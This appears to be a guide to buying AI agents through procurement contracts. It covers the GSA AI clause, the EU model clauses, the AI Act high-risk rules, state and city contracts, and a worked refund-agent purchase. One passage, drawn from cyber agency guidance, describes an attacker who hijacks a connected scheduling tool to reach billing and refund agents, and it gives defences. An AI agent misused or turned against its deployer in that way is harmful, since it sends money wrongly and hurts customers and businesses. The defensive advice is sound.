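GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to its own purchasing rules that takes effect before the formal rulemaking. GSA says it will publish a proposed rule and take comments later, so the wording could change again. In *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, GSA's senior procurement executive, Koses (2026), allowed contracting officers to use the new text at once and required them to include it in new solicitations from the effective date. Officers may also add the change to a contract already in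 force "with appropriate consideration", meaning that the supplier gets something in return.

Anyone looking for the official text should check the date of the copy, because the July version of Koses's memo predates the final AI clause. GSA updated the memo on 28 September. According to the memo, GSA does not expect to publish marked-up comparisons and encourages readers to use AI tools to compare versions. The law firms' comparisons are useful partly for this reason, but a buyer who wants to copy a sentence should take it from the official text.

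Suppliers on the Multiple Award Schedule get the clause through a periodic contract update called a refresh. GSA scheduled Refresh 34, which includes the clause, for 6 November 2026, according to Wiley. That date could slip too. GSA dropped the clause from Refresh 31 in March, and in April National Law Review expected it in Refresh 32. Suppliers would have had 60 days to accept Refresh 32, and GSA could decline to extend the contracts of those that did not. If GSA kept to 6 November and the same period applied, suppliers would have until 5 January 2027. An agency ordering an agent from the Schedule should therefore check that the supplier's contract includes the clause rather than rely on the date.

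The retailer lacks GSA's buying power and rulebook but may benefit from both. A vendor that sells its agent to federal agencies has to build the step summary, the API and the audit trail, and turning them on for another customer should take little extra work. The retailer can ask whether the vendor sells the same agent under GSAR 552.239-7001. TechNet warned that the clause would create a distinct federal way of running AI services, so the vendor may answer that its government edition is a separate product. The retailer can then ask for a quote for that edition.

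## Documents the supplier must hand over: the EU's model procurement clauses

The GSA clause gives an agency little evidence before it signs. Buyers in Europe can start from the European Commission's model clauses, which require the supplier to provide more documents under the contract. The clauses are written for public bodies that buy AI systems, and a private company can copy them. A buyer who fills them in carefully would get much of a failure mode list and an audit trail specification, but would still have to write its own escalation thresholds. The supplier would owe none of these documents until both sides had signed.

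### Who wrote the clauses

The clauses grew out of a set that the City of Amsterdam wrote in 2018. In April 2023, a network of public purchasers adapted that set in the Public Buyers Community's *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of artificial intelligence* (2023). That September, Jeroen Naves of the law firm Pels Rijcken set out a version for high-risk systems in *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which was not an official EU document.

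The current edition is dated February 2025. The Commission released it on 5 March 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice publishes updated AI model contractual clauses* (2025). The edition consists of a full version for high-risk AI, a light version for other AI and a commentary. An OECD database entry from May 2026, *Model Contractual Clauses for the Public Procurement of Non-High-Risk AI* (2026), still lists the February 2025 text.

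The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) opens with a warning that it is a working document and not the Commission's official position. Using the clauses is voluntary, and anyone who does so is fully responsible for the result. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* (2025), the public procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells called the 2025 update "really minor" and found the commentary of little help in fitting the clauses into the rest of a contract.

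The Oregon State Bar's *A resource map EU model clauses for AI procurement* describes the clauses as fast becoming a source of best practice for private contracts too. It bases this on the opinion of several law firms that companies may find them useful, and it gives no count of signed contracts. The retailer can therefore offer the clauses to a vendor as a sensible starting point, but cannot present them as terms that other vendors already accept.

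### The high-risk and light versions

The high-risk and light versions of the clauses share most of their text. Both require the supplier to manage risks, hand over technical documentation and instructions, keep logs and build in ways for people to oversee the system. The high-risk version adds a quality management system, a conformity check before delivery and a right for the buyer to audit the supplier. In place of an audit right, the light version only requires the supplier to provide information showing its compliance when the buyer first asks for it, according to its Finnish translation, the European Commission's *Mallisopimuslausekkeet muiden kuin suuririskisten tekoälyjärjestelmien julkisia hankintoja varten* (2025). This is much weaker than an audit right because the supplier chooses what to send.

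The light version is stricter in some places. It requires the supplier to help the buyer assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and explain individual decisions, while the high-risk version makes both duties optional. The two versions also define a "substantial modification" differently, which matters when the supplier replaces the model. In the high-risk version, a change does not count if the supplier planned it in the original conformity check. A supplier that had planned a new model every year could switch models without another conformity check or an extra audit, although it would still have to keep its risk records up to date. The light version has no such exception, but a change counts only if it affects compliance with the clauses or alters the system's purpose, and the supplier will usually be the first to judge that. The retailer can avoid disputes by agreeing with the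 supplier that a new model, and every change on AIUC's list of reasons to reassess, always counts as a substantial modification.

### What each clause adds to the buyer's documents

The Commission modelled the clauses on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The table matches the main clauses to the Act and to the four documents.

| Supplier's duty | Model clause | AI Act | Document it helps to fill |
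|---|---|---|---|
| Identify, test and record risks | Article 2 | Article 9 | Failure mode list |
| Write technical documentation | Article 4, Annex C | Article 11, Annex IV | Failure mode list, with test reports |
| Log events automatically | Article 5 | Article 12 | Audit trail specification |
| Write instructions for use | Article 4, Annex D | Article 13 | Failure mode list and audit trail specification |
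| Make human oversight possible | Article 7, Annex F | Article 14 | Escalation thresholds |
| Cooperate with an audit | Article 20, high-risk version only | None of these articles | Third-party validation, if an independent auditor does the work |

For risk management, the supplier must identify the risks it knows of or could reasonably foresee, in both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It then adopts measures against them and tests whether the measures work. It must set its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing. If the buyer asks, it must also run the tests in the buyer's environment, where the retailer's gift orders would show up.

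The buyer writes the required accuracy into Annex G, which the Commission left blank. If the retailer allows at most 1% wrong decisions, the vendor would need 300 representative test cases without an error to support that figure with 95% confidence, by the 3/*n* rule. If the agent made one error, the vendor would need about 475 cases in total.

The clauses address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights because they copy the purpose of the AI Act. A hiring agent that marks down older applicants clearly poses such a risk, but a refund agent that pays $40 twice probably does not. A vendor could therefore leave double payments out of its risk records and still comply. The retailer should add financial loss, to itself and to its customers, to the list of risks. It should also change the rule that lets the supplier judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, since the retailer would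 bear most of the loss.

The technical documentation must let the buyer or a third party judge whether the system complies. Annex C covers the system's version, limitations and foreseeable unintended outcomes, as well as the outside models and tools the supplier built on. The supplier must also include its test logs and all its test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, so the buyer knows who can answer questions. But Annex C does not require a trigger, a failure rate or a number of trials for each failure, so the retailer should attach its own failure mode table.

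The instructions for use are a shorter document for the people who run the system. They include the expected accuracy, the conditions known to reduce it, the maintenance the system needs, and how to collect and read the logs.

Under the record-keeping clause, the supplier must keep the logs for the whole contract and hand them over when it ends. For a two-year contract, that is four times the Act's six-month minimum. Real-time access is optional, but the retailer should choose it because it wants to match payments every day. The clause covers only logs under the supplier's control, which may exclude the model developer's logs, and does not specify which fields each entry must contain.

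The oversight clause requires that staff be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. It does not require the agent itself to stop and ask. The buyer has to add that requirement in Annex F, which is also blank, and the sentence that makes Annex F binding is optional. The retailer should keep that sentence and paste its escalation specification into the annex.

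The audit clause is the strongest. The buyer can inspect the supplier once per calendar year and after any substantial modification, interview its staff, visit its premises and bring in an independent auditor. If the supplier doesn't repair a defect by the deadline in the audit report, it is in default. The buyer pays the auditor and a reasonable fee for the supplier's time, but doesn't owe that fee if the audit uncovers a breach. A retailer with one refund agent may not want to pay for a yearly audit, but it can still request one when the vendor substantially changes the model.

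The conformity check is less useful as independent evidence because the supplier carries it out itself. The supplier confirms that its quality system follows the clauses, checks its own documentation for compliance and verifies that it built the system as described. A vendor that mentions a "conformity assessment" may mean only this self-check.

### When the documents arrive

The supplier must provide the technical documentation and risk records at delivery, which the clauses define as the moment when the supplier announces that the system is ready for use. If the risk records showed that the agent paid twice in 6 of 200 simulated time-outs, the retailer would learn this only after signing the contract.

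The clauses are a schedule to a longer contract, and Cooley's *Model contractual clauses for AI procurement in the EU* notes that they do not cover payment, acceptance or liability. A buyer that wants to withhold payment until it has read and accepted the documents therefore has to write that condition into the main contract. The simplest way to get the documents earlier is to ask every bidder for drafts of Annexes C and D. A vendor that has done the work can fill in most of both before it knows who the customer is.

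### Which agents are high-risk

An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. It can also be high-risk if its intended purpose falls within one of eight areas, which National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. A system in one of these areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

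The refund agent fits none of the eight high-risk areas. It would fit one if the retailer also let it decide which customers may buy on credit, because the Act lists credit assessment. A hiring agent that ranks applicants falls within the employment area, but one that only books interview rooms probably would not count as high-risk.

The AI Act's high-risk category does not depend on how much money an agent can lose. A refund agent that wrongly paid $40 to each of a retailer's 2,000 customers in one month would cost the retailer $80,000 and still not be classed as high-risk. A vendor that answers a safety question with "our product is not high-risk under the AI Act" has told the retailer only which rules apply.

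The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published for comment on 19 May, address agents. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission would assess connected agents as one system if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A vendor could not avoid the rules by having one agent read CVs, a second score them and a third send rejections. Having a recruiter approve each decision would not take the system out of the category either, because high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway.

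Neither position is binding yet. The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. A buyer of a hiring agent can reasonably use the draft for planning, since national authorities will probably consult the guidelines when they enforce the Act.

### When the buyer becomes the provider

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, as Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains. The clauses define it as the use that the buyer intends. The difference hardly matters for a product with one function, but it matters more for an enterprise agent platform, because customers often decide what to build after paying for it.

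Suppose the retailer buys such a platform for refunds, and its HR department later uses it to build an agent that ranks applicants for Christmas jobs. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that creating an agent to screen CVs can turn a company into a provider under Article 25. A company can also become a provider by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose or by putting its own brand on someone else's high-risk system. Once the high-risk rules apply, the retailer would have to assess and declare conformity, attach the CE mark, register the system in an EU database and write technical documentation describing the inner workings of a platform it did not build.

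Under Article 25, as the EU adopted it in 2024, the original provider must cooperate with a company in that position and supply the necessary information and technical access, unless the provider has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. The retailer should therefore check the platform's terms for a ban on use in hiring, which could remove the retailer's claim to the documents as well as its permission to use the platform for that purpose.

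Under the same article, a company whose tool or service becomes part of a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider what information, technical access and help it will give. For the hiring agent, this could be the firm whose software extracts text from CVs. Companies that publish free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. None of this applies to the refund agent, so the retailer depends on its vendor's contracts with the payment company and the model developer.

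### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems in the eight areas. The EU postponed them in an amending law known as the Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the eight areas, including hiring agents, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Omnibus did not change the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows.

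The Act gives systems already on the market a grace period, and the Omnibus clarified its scope, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In the 2024 text, the high-risk duties applied to such a system only once its design changed significantly. A vendor that releases a hiring agent in November 2027 might therefore owe a private buyer the documents only if their contract requires them.

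The Commission's commentary, which the Oregon State Bar quotes, describes the clauses as "intended to apply until the AI Act is fully applicable". A buyer can write the Act's future duties into a contract today, and the postponement makes this more valuable. If the retailer signs a two-year contract for a hiring agent in November 2026, the high-risk duties will apply for roughly the last 11 months. The contract could require the documents at delivery and the legal conformity assessment by, say, September 2027, and let the retailer leave without penalty if the vendor misses that date. It should also state who pays for the assessment. A vendor that expects the customer to share the cost should say so in its offer.

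A vendor can fairly object to being held to technical standards that are unfinished and may change. Suppliers that follow the EU's harmonised standards will be presumed to comply with the Act, but Data Protection Report found only three available as drafts in May, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management. Most of the others were still in preparation, and the Commission has yet to issue its guidelines on risk and quality management. But vendors can list known failures without any standard, so the delay does not justify withholding that list.

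### Where the clauses fit agents poorly

The Commission's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include agents, but the oversight clause suits a system that gives advice. A person who can "disregard, override or reverse the output" can reject a bad recommendation, but may be unable to undo a refund that an agent has already sent by bank transfer. The clause also requires a stop button that brings the system to "a halt in a safe state", and someone has to define that state for a refund agent. If the agent stops after the payment company has sent the money but before recording the payment, a clerk may pay the customer again. The retailer could define a safe state as one in which the agent starts no new payments and lists every case it left unfinished.

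A purpose that the buyer sets after purchase causes more trouble, because the supplier's risk analysis, tests and accuracy levels all depend on it. If the retailer buys a platform and describes its purpose as "customer service", the vendor can comply with a general analysis that never mentions gift orders. If the retailer then builds an agent for a new purpose, the vendor does not have to repeat the conformity check, because that duty covers only the supplier's own modifications. The retailer should complete a separate description for each agent and agree that no agent goes live for a new purpose until the vendor has updated the risk records and run new tests. The vendor may charge for this, and it would be reasonable to pay. Anyone who copies the high-risk template should also correct its definition of the intended purpose, which refers to Annex B (data sets) instead of Annex A, where the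 purpose is described.

The clauses also assume a supplier that controls the whole system. The supplier has to describe the outside models and tools it uses, but the clauses don't require it to pass its obligations on to the companies that provide them, so the buyer can audit only the vendor. The data clause is even harder to meet for a vendor that builds on another company's model, because the supplier must ensure that the training data are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. A vendor that rents its model from OpenAI and signs this clause is promising something it cannot check. The Commission warns in its own note that the data clause assumes the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data sets. For the refund agent, the retailer can limit the clause to data the vendor controls, such as the returns cases it used for testing, and require the vendor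 to pass on whatever the model developer discloses about the rest.

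## What American states and cities have obtained in their contracts

The GSA clause and the EU's model clauses show what public buyers want from AI vendors. American states have been signing AI contracts for years, but very little of the text concerns how the AI behaves. Cities have persuaded hundreds of vendors to fill in a standard disclosure form, but the answers often lack test results, and the form has no question about when an agent must stop and ask a person.

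### What 215 state contracts contain

Kim and Kesari (2026) analysed 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida in their memo *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit policy organisation, published the memo in June. They divided the contracts into 3,771 provisions and sorted these by subject. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their percentages.

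| Subject | Examples | Share of provisions | Approximate number | Contracts that must have none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | Events outside a party's control, indemnification | 77% | 2,904 | Cannot tell |
| Transparency | Audit rights, reporting duties | 5.3% | 200 | At least 15 |
| Cybersecurity | Encryption, breach notices, access controls | 3.0% | 113 | At least 100 |
| Fairness and accountability | Non-discrimination, bias testing | 2.4% | 91 | At least 120 |
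| Not described | None given | 12.3% | 464 | Cannot tell |

The contracts average 17 or 18 provisions each, and fewer than one on transparency. The last column assumes that the provisions are spread as widely as possible. If each of the 91 fairness provisions were in a different contract, 124 of the 215 contracts would have none. The real number with none is probably higher, because a contract with a clause on bias testing will often have one on discrimination too.

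Kim and Kesari describe the research as ongoing. They don't explain how they chose 215 contracts from the more than 1,000 they identified in the three states, or how they sorted provisions by subject. Another reader might well sort some differently. But even if the true number of fairness provisions were twice as high, more than 30 contracts would still have none.

### What the counts cannot show

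The 77% measures how much of the text is boilerplate, meaning standard text that appears in most contracts, and some boilerplate is important. Kim and Kesari count indemnification clauses as boilerplate, although these clauses decide which party covers the losses when somebody brings a claim. If an agent pays the wrong people, the indemnity may be worth more to the state than anything on bias testing.

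The transparency figure may overstate or understate what states can find out. An audit right may let a state inspect a vendor's invoices but not its test results, and the percentages don't separate the two. But 17 provisions is short for a government software contract, so some of the 215 may be addenda to longer agreements that contain the missing clauses.

The counts also don't show whether anyone uses the rights. Kim and Kesari describe MiDAS, an unemployment benefits system with automated fraud detection that Michigan bought from Fast Enterprises in 2013. By 2015 it had wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud, with a false-positive rate of 93%, according to the memo. Neither that contract nor the one for its replacement had meaningful provisions on algorithmic transparency, bias testing or independent audits. Kim and Kesari believe that such clauses could have exposed the errors.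 That is plausible, but only if someone at the agency had invoked the clauses and read the results. The state might also have found the errors by rechecking a sample of accusations itself.

The memo also doesn't count agents. Its wider figures come from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, which identified 621 state AI contracts in a 2023 dataset, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent. Those contracts had an average term of seven years. Kim and Kesari note that states also acquire AI by renewing broader technology contracts whose products now include it. An agent could arrive the same way, as a new feature of software that a state agreed to buy before considering agents.

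### How one contract becomes the template for many states

A state agency can buy an AI system in three ways. It can invite competing bids, use an exemption for emergencies or for products with only one supplier, or join a contract that another state has already negotiated. The third way is called cooperative purchasing, and most of it runs through NASPO ValuePoint, the joint purchasing arm of the association of state procurement officials. According to Kim and Kesari, more than four in five of the contracts in EPIC's data came through NASPO ValuePoint.

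NASPO ValuePoint explains that a lead state and a small team from other states write the request for proposals, evaluate the bids and recommend the winners. The winners sign a master agreement. Another state can use the agreement by signing a participating addendum with the supplier. The addendum can add terms, and the state's agencies place orders once it is signed.

Iowa's addendum with Deloitte, NASPO ValuePoint's *Participating Addendum*, carries over much of the master agreement, which Utah had led. Under the addendum, software licences take a form "substantially similar" to the one attached to the master agreement. The buyer and the software company sign that licence as part of the order, so any weakness in the form that Utah accepted could end up in an Iowa agency's contract.

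This can help a buyer with few staff. If the master agreement required every supplier of an AI agent to list the agent's failure modes with measured rates, a county with 20,000 residents and no technology lawyer could buy a refund agent and get the list without negotiating for it. If the master agreement has no terms on agents, the county has to think of the requirement itself and persuade the supplier to accept it for one small order.

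In 2026 Utah awarded contracts for cloud services and software to 58 suppliers. The agreements took effect on 16 September, and the portfolio runs until 2036. The team behind them came from Utah, Arizona, Missouri, Nevada, Washington and Wisconsin. The portfolio they replaced dated from 2016, six years before ChatGPT appeared. Utah and its suppliers can amend the new agreements, but if they don't, anything the team overlooked could still be missing in 2036.

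### The GovAI Coalition's forms

Cities have worked together on what to ask vendors. San José's privacy staff found vendors hesitant to give information about privacy and data use, and colleagues in other governments had the same trouble. About 50 agencies met in November 2023 and published a set of templates in March 2024, according to the City of San José's web page *Government AI Coalition*. Kim and Kesari put the GovAI Coalition's membership at more than 3,000 people from 900 agencies. In April 2026 San José's council voted unanimously to make the coalition an independent nonprofit, according to Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit*.

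Two of the templates are for buying AI. The vendor completes the AI FactSheet during procurement, and the vendor agreement supplies contract clauses. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institute, considered both critical to reforming how governments buy AI, though one author worked for San José.

In the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, the vendor describes the system's purpose, default settings, model, training and test data, inputs and outputs. The vendor also states its performance measures and current results, known biases, and the conditions under which the system works well or badly. It explains how it updates the model and whether customers can stay on the old one. Other fields cover monitoring, outside studies, accessibility and how to report problems.

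A city might want the refund agent to repay families for cancelled swimming lessons. The table compares the four documents the city would need with the closest fields on the form.

| Document | Nearest field on the FactSheet | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode list | "Poor Conditions", which covers limitations, kinds of error and what makes them more likely | Separate entries with a measured rate, number of trials and control for each failure |
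| Escalation thresholds | None; one question covers whether people can override outputs | When the agent stops, who takes the case and what enforces the stop |
| Audit trail specification | A hint about ways to review past actions, under the question on reporting problems | Events logged, retention period and export |
| Third-party validation | A question on studies of bias, accuracy or disparate impact, with methods and results | Attack tests, and proof of independence, since the vendor's own study also qualifies |

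The form covers some points well that a buyer might forget. To answer "Poor Conditions" properly, a vendor has to name the circumstances in which errors become more likely, and these can start the trigger column in a failure list. The question about updates is also useful, because a city that can stay on the old model has time to test the new one.

The form's wording suits software that makes predictions better than software that acts. The vendor has to explain how the system handles outliers and whether subject matter experts can understand its outcomes, but the form has no field for the agent's tools or permissions. A vendor could complete every field without mentioning that the agent can send money to a new bank account, so the city should add a question about what the agent can change and who can undo it.

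The FactSheet is also a description, and a buyer's reliance on it does not by itself make it a promise. The city can attach the completed form to the signed contract, have the vendor warrant that the answers are accurate, and require a new version whenever the model, tools or permissions change.

San José's Digital Privacy Office first rates the risk of each purchase. Low-risk systems go through without delay, while high-risk ones need an impact assessment and a FactSheet, which the cybersecurity and privacy teams review before testing. This keeps the workload manageable, but the result depends on how staff rate the risk. Someone who thinks of the swimming refunds as clerical work might rate the agent low-risk. A city could avoid that by requiring a FactSheet for any system that can send money or change records.

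### What vendors wrote on the forms

Kuehnert and colleagues report that hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public organisations have used the FactSheet. Vendors often have to complete one before they can join the coalition or sell to its members. Washington DC's *AI Procurement Handbook* includes a FactSheet template in an appendix.

Kuehnert and colleagues scored their 39 completed forms against a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. Two researchers graded each answer from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive) and settled disagreements by discussion. Vendors did best at explaining a product's purpose and limits, with 16 of 39 forms earning the top score. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score. Most forms also got the lowest score on governance, where some vendors left the field blank or gave broken links.

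The vendors' answers about failure and performance would be of little use to the city. One vendor, asked when its system performs poorly, wrote that outcomes "totally depend on the use case". Another, asked about performance, claimed that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90%. That figure is useful to a finance department, but it doesn't measure whether a refund agent pays the right family. None of the vendors that reported results had tested on a public dataset, so a buyer could not compare products.

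These 39 forms are a small share of those that vendors have completed, and the researchers volunteered with the coalition while they studied it. Volunteering could have made them lenient, but they scored the forms harshly. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a form is complete, so being listed in its registry does not mean anyone has verified the answers. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to base a quality certification on the forms alone.

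Vendors may leave out detail partly because of who will read their answers. An earlier edition, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, warned vendors that their answers would go into a registry and might become public. The registry is also a marketplace, so vendors write for future customers as well as the city they are selling to. One public official told the researchers that it didn't matter how a product was programmed, only how it solved the problem, which gives a vendor little reason to add detail. Buyers could ask for a short public version and a confidential one with failure rates and thresholds, although a public records law may still require disclosure of the confidential version.

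A private retailer whose vendor also sells to cities can look for the vendor's FactSheet in the registry and compare the answers with what the salesperson said.

### Do buyers have enough bargaining power?

A buyer may know what to ask for and still not get it. Williams writes in the Observer, without giving a source, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google account for 88% of companies' use of LLMs. If that is roughly right, most vendors of agents are customers of one of these three companies. A vendor can't promise a city a month's notice of a model change if the model's developer gives the vendor only a week.

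Standard terms can also change after the sale. Williams reports that GitHub, the code-sharing company, changed its rules on training data in early 2026, and that customers on cheaper subscriptions found their private data was being used for training. A contract that incorporates a company's online terms "as updated from time to time" may permit such changes, and a buyer can guard against them by incorporating a dated copy instead.

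Liability is the most serious part of the problem. Williams writes that vendors increasingly exclude important AI-related harms from the liability clauses of agent contracts. She cites no contracts and works for a consultancy that advises on responsible AI, so her article is weak evidence of how common this is. The count of state provisions doesn't show how common it is either, because it groups indemnities with clauses about floods and strikes. A better study would record who pays when the AI causes a loss, up to what amount, and with which exceptions.

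Buyers may not be able to insure the gap either. Squire Patton Boggs' *What GCs should consider for US AI deployment in 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for in-house lawyers, warns that major insurers are moving to exclude losses caused by AI agents, though other companies, such as AIUC, sell cover for them. If the swimming agent sent 40 refunds of $90 to the wrong families, the city would still owe the right families $3,600, which it could absorb. It would struggle much more if the agent sent hundreds of children's medical notes to strangers and both the vendor's contract and the city's insurance excluded the agent's autonomous actions.

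The Open Contracting Partnership warns public buyers that terms vendors cannot feasibly accept may prolong negotiations or cause them to fail. A vendor has good reason to refuse unlimited liability for anything a model produces, but much less reason to refuse liability for controls it built and described itself. If the vendor states that its payment software blocks refunds above $250 and a $900 refund goes out, the fault is in the vendor's software, whatever the model did. A city can ask the vendor to pay for that loss without asking it to guarantee the model.

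### Whether buying together solves the problem

The median contract in EPIC's data was worth about $1 million, probably too little to make a large technology company rewrite its terms. NASPO ValuePoint argues that states get better value and terms by combining their spending in one solicitation.

A 2021 software negotiation suggests that this works up to a point. The bidder's responses in NASPO ValuePoint's *CTR060025 Master Agreement* show that Oracle withdrew an objection to the shared text, but the parties left Oracle's supplemental terms for each participating state to negotiate separately. This kept the master agreement cleaner and let Oracle discuss its own terms with one state at a time. This was one contract, and it did not concern AI, but a company that sells agents could use the same approach.

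Pooling also gives states power over the companies that sign, which may not be the ones that matter most. The 58 suppliers in the new NASPO portfolio include consultancies such as Deloitte and resellers of other companies' products, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A state that obtains one of those three developers' agents through a reseller adds another company to the supply chain. Competition among the suppliers can lower a reseller's margin, but no supplier can make a model developer disclose its test results.

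Sharing questions has had a clearer effect. Vendors were reluctant to answer San José on its own, but hundreds have since completed the coalition's form, which is less work for them because they can reuse their answers. The missing results show that shared questions have limited effect when agencies will buy even if the answers are poor. Kim and Kesari recommend making the fact sheet a condition of award and of every renewal, with shorter contracts so that renewals come sooner. The condition would need to specify adequate answers, because a vendor could otherwise meet it with answers like "totally depends."

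They also propose that a group of states draft standard AI clauses through NASPO, which they think would take 12 months. The new master agreements are already in force, so the quickest way to add those clauses is through the participating addendum. If ten states agreed on the same text for agents and each refused to sign an addendum without it, a supplier would face ten states at the stage where Oracle faced one.

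## A worked purchase, from request for proposals to signature

This section describes how the retailer with 2,000 refund requests a month buys its agent. The retailer, vendors, prices and trial results are fictional, but the steps follow published advice from law firms, cyber security agencies and the Open Contracting Partnership. Much of that advice concerns government purchases or large projects, so a mid-sized company buying one product has to adapt it.

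The purchase takes 12 weeks: one to decide what the agent may do, three for vendors to answer, two to read their documents, four for a trial and two to settle the contract.

### Step 1: deciding what the agent may touch

Before contacting any vendor, the head of finance writes down what the agent will read, change and pay. IMDA separates the factors that make a mistake more harmful, such as irreversible actions and access to sensitive data, from those that make one more likely, such as freedom to choose the steps and exposure to outside material. Both kinds apply to a refund agent, which sends money, sees customers' addresses and reads emails from strangers.

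The strictest official advice might rule out this purchase. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals the same advice and recommended that a person review and approve what an agent does. But the agencies also describe a gradual approach, in which an organisation starts with narrow access, widens it in stages and requires approval for high-impact actions. The retailer judges that a $40 refund to the card the customer used is low-impact and a $900 refund is not. A retailer selling medical products might reasonably decide that its customers' messages are too sensitive for any agent.

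The agencies also suggest asking whether a simpler change would be enough. The retailer considers a rule, with no AI model, that refunds any unopened item once the warehouse scans it. But most of its requests come with a message that somebody has to interpret, so the retailer goes ahead with the agent.

In one scenario from the agencies' guidance, an organisation connects a scheduling tool to its customer support agent and checks the tool's permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over the tool and uses it to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. The retailer therefore gives the refund agent its own access token, shares nothing between it and the agent that books deliveries, and has the payment system check permission for every refund.

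The finished note allows the agent to read orders and refund up to $250 to the original card, but never to pay a new card or change an order. It also sets how much evidence the retailer should demand. If the agent only proposed refunds, a clerk would see each one and the retailer could do without outside validation. Because the agent pays refunds itself, the retailer needs measured failure rates for payments, software-enforced thresholds and a complete log. The retailer will go without outside validation for a while, but only if the agent's limit stays low.

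### Step 2: the request for proposals

Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in AI procurement* (2026) advises buyers to describe the problem and the outcome they want instead of naming a technology. The retailer asks for same-day decisions on 80% of requests, with no more than 2% wrong.

The buyer does not offer to pay the vendor for each refund settled without staff. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), a law firm's contract guide, describes deals in which the supplier earns a bonus for each second it saves. A similar bonus for each refund would give the vendor a reason to make the agent stop less often, which would defeat the purpose of the thresholds.

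The retailer asks for the four safety documents and the incident history in these words:

The request for proposals asks each vendor for five items about the agent in its offer: a list of the ways the agent can fail with the offered tools, with measured rates and numbers of trials; the conditions at which the agent stops and passes a case to a person, and what enforces each one; the events the agent logs, how long the vendor keeps them and how the buyer exports them; reports of tests by outsiders, naming the version and tools they tested; and incidents in the last 24 months, with the dates on which the vendor learned of each and told customers. The vendor must attach each item or state that it is confidential, does not exist or is held by another company. If an item is confidential, the vendor must give its title, date, version and length, and the conditions on which the buyer may read it.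 If it does not exist, the vendor must say whether it will produce it, and by what date. If another company holds it, the vendor must name that company and say what it has asked it for. Stating that an item does not exist will not exclude an offer, but a blank, or an answer that the buyer finds to be untrue, will.

The last two sentences let a vendor that has never tested its agent admit this and still compete. Without them, the vendor has an incentive to send something vague, as vendors did on the GovAI Coalition's forms. Once the vendor admits the gap, the retailer knows which document to replace and has several weeks to do it.

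The Open Contracting Partnership also recommends fixing and weighting the criteria before reading any proposal. The retailer gives evidence 40 points out of 100: 12 for the failure mode list, eight each for the thresholds and the audit trail, and six each for outside validation and the incident history. A document that covers the current agent earns full marks. One that covers only the model, an old version or part of the subject earns half. An answer of "does not exist" earns a quarter if the vendor commits to a date, and nothing if it doesn't. A confidential document that nobody at the retailer may read earns nothing, because otherwise vendors would gain by calling every missing document confidential.

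Performance figures need a definition too. Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* warns that buyers confuse accuracy with precision, the share of positive results that are right. It also warns that recall, the share of true cases found, can suffer when precision improves. Suppose 1,600 of the 2,000 customers are due a refund, and an agent pays 1,500 of them along with 20 people who are due nothing. Its accuracy is 94%, the share of requests it decided correctly, and its precision is 98.7%, the share of its payments that were right. A vendor could advertise the precision without mentioning the 100 customers the agent missed. The retailer asks the vendor to report both wrong payments and missed refunds.

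The retailer also attaches its draft contract terms and asks bidders to mark any they can't accept. Objections are easier to deal with in week 3 than in week 12, after the retailer has turned down the other bidders. The retailer keeps the criteria, scores and reasons on file to help whoever handles the renewal.

Four vendors answer, but one leaves two items blank, ignores a reminder and drops out. A small company that sells only refund agents (the specialist) sends a list of failure modes with rates for half the entries, admits that no outsider has tested the agent and promises a report by a fixed date. It earns 29.5 points for evidence. A subscription service with published terms earns 27. A large platform company says it has test results but won't show them to any customer, and earns 18. The retailer shortlists the specialist.

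### Step 3: reading the confidential documents

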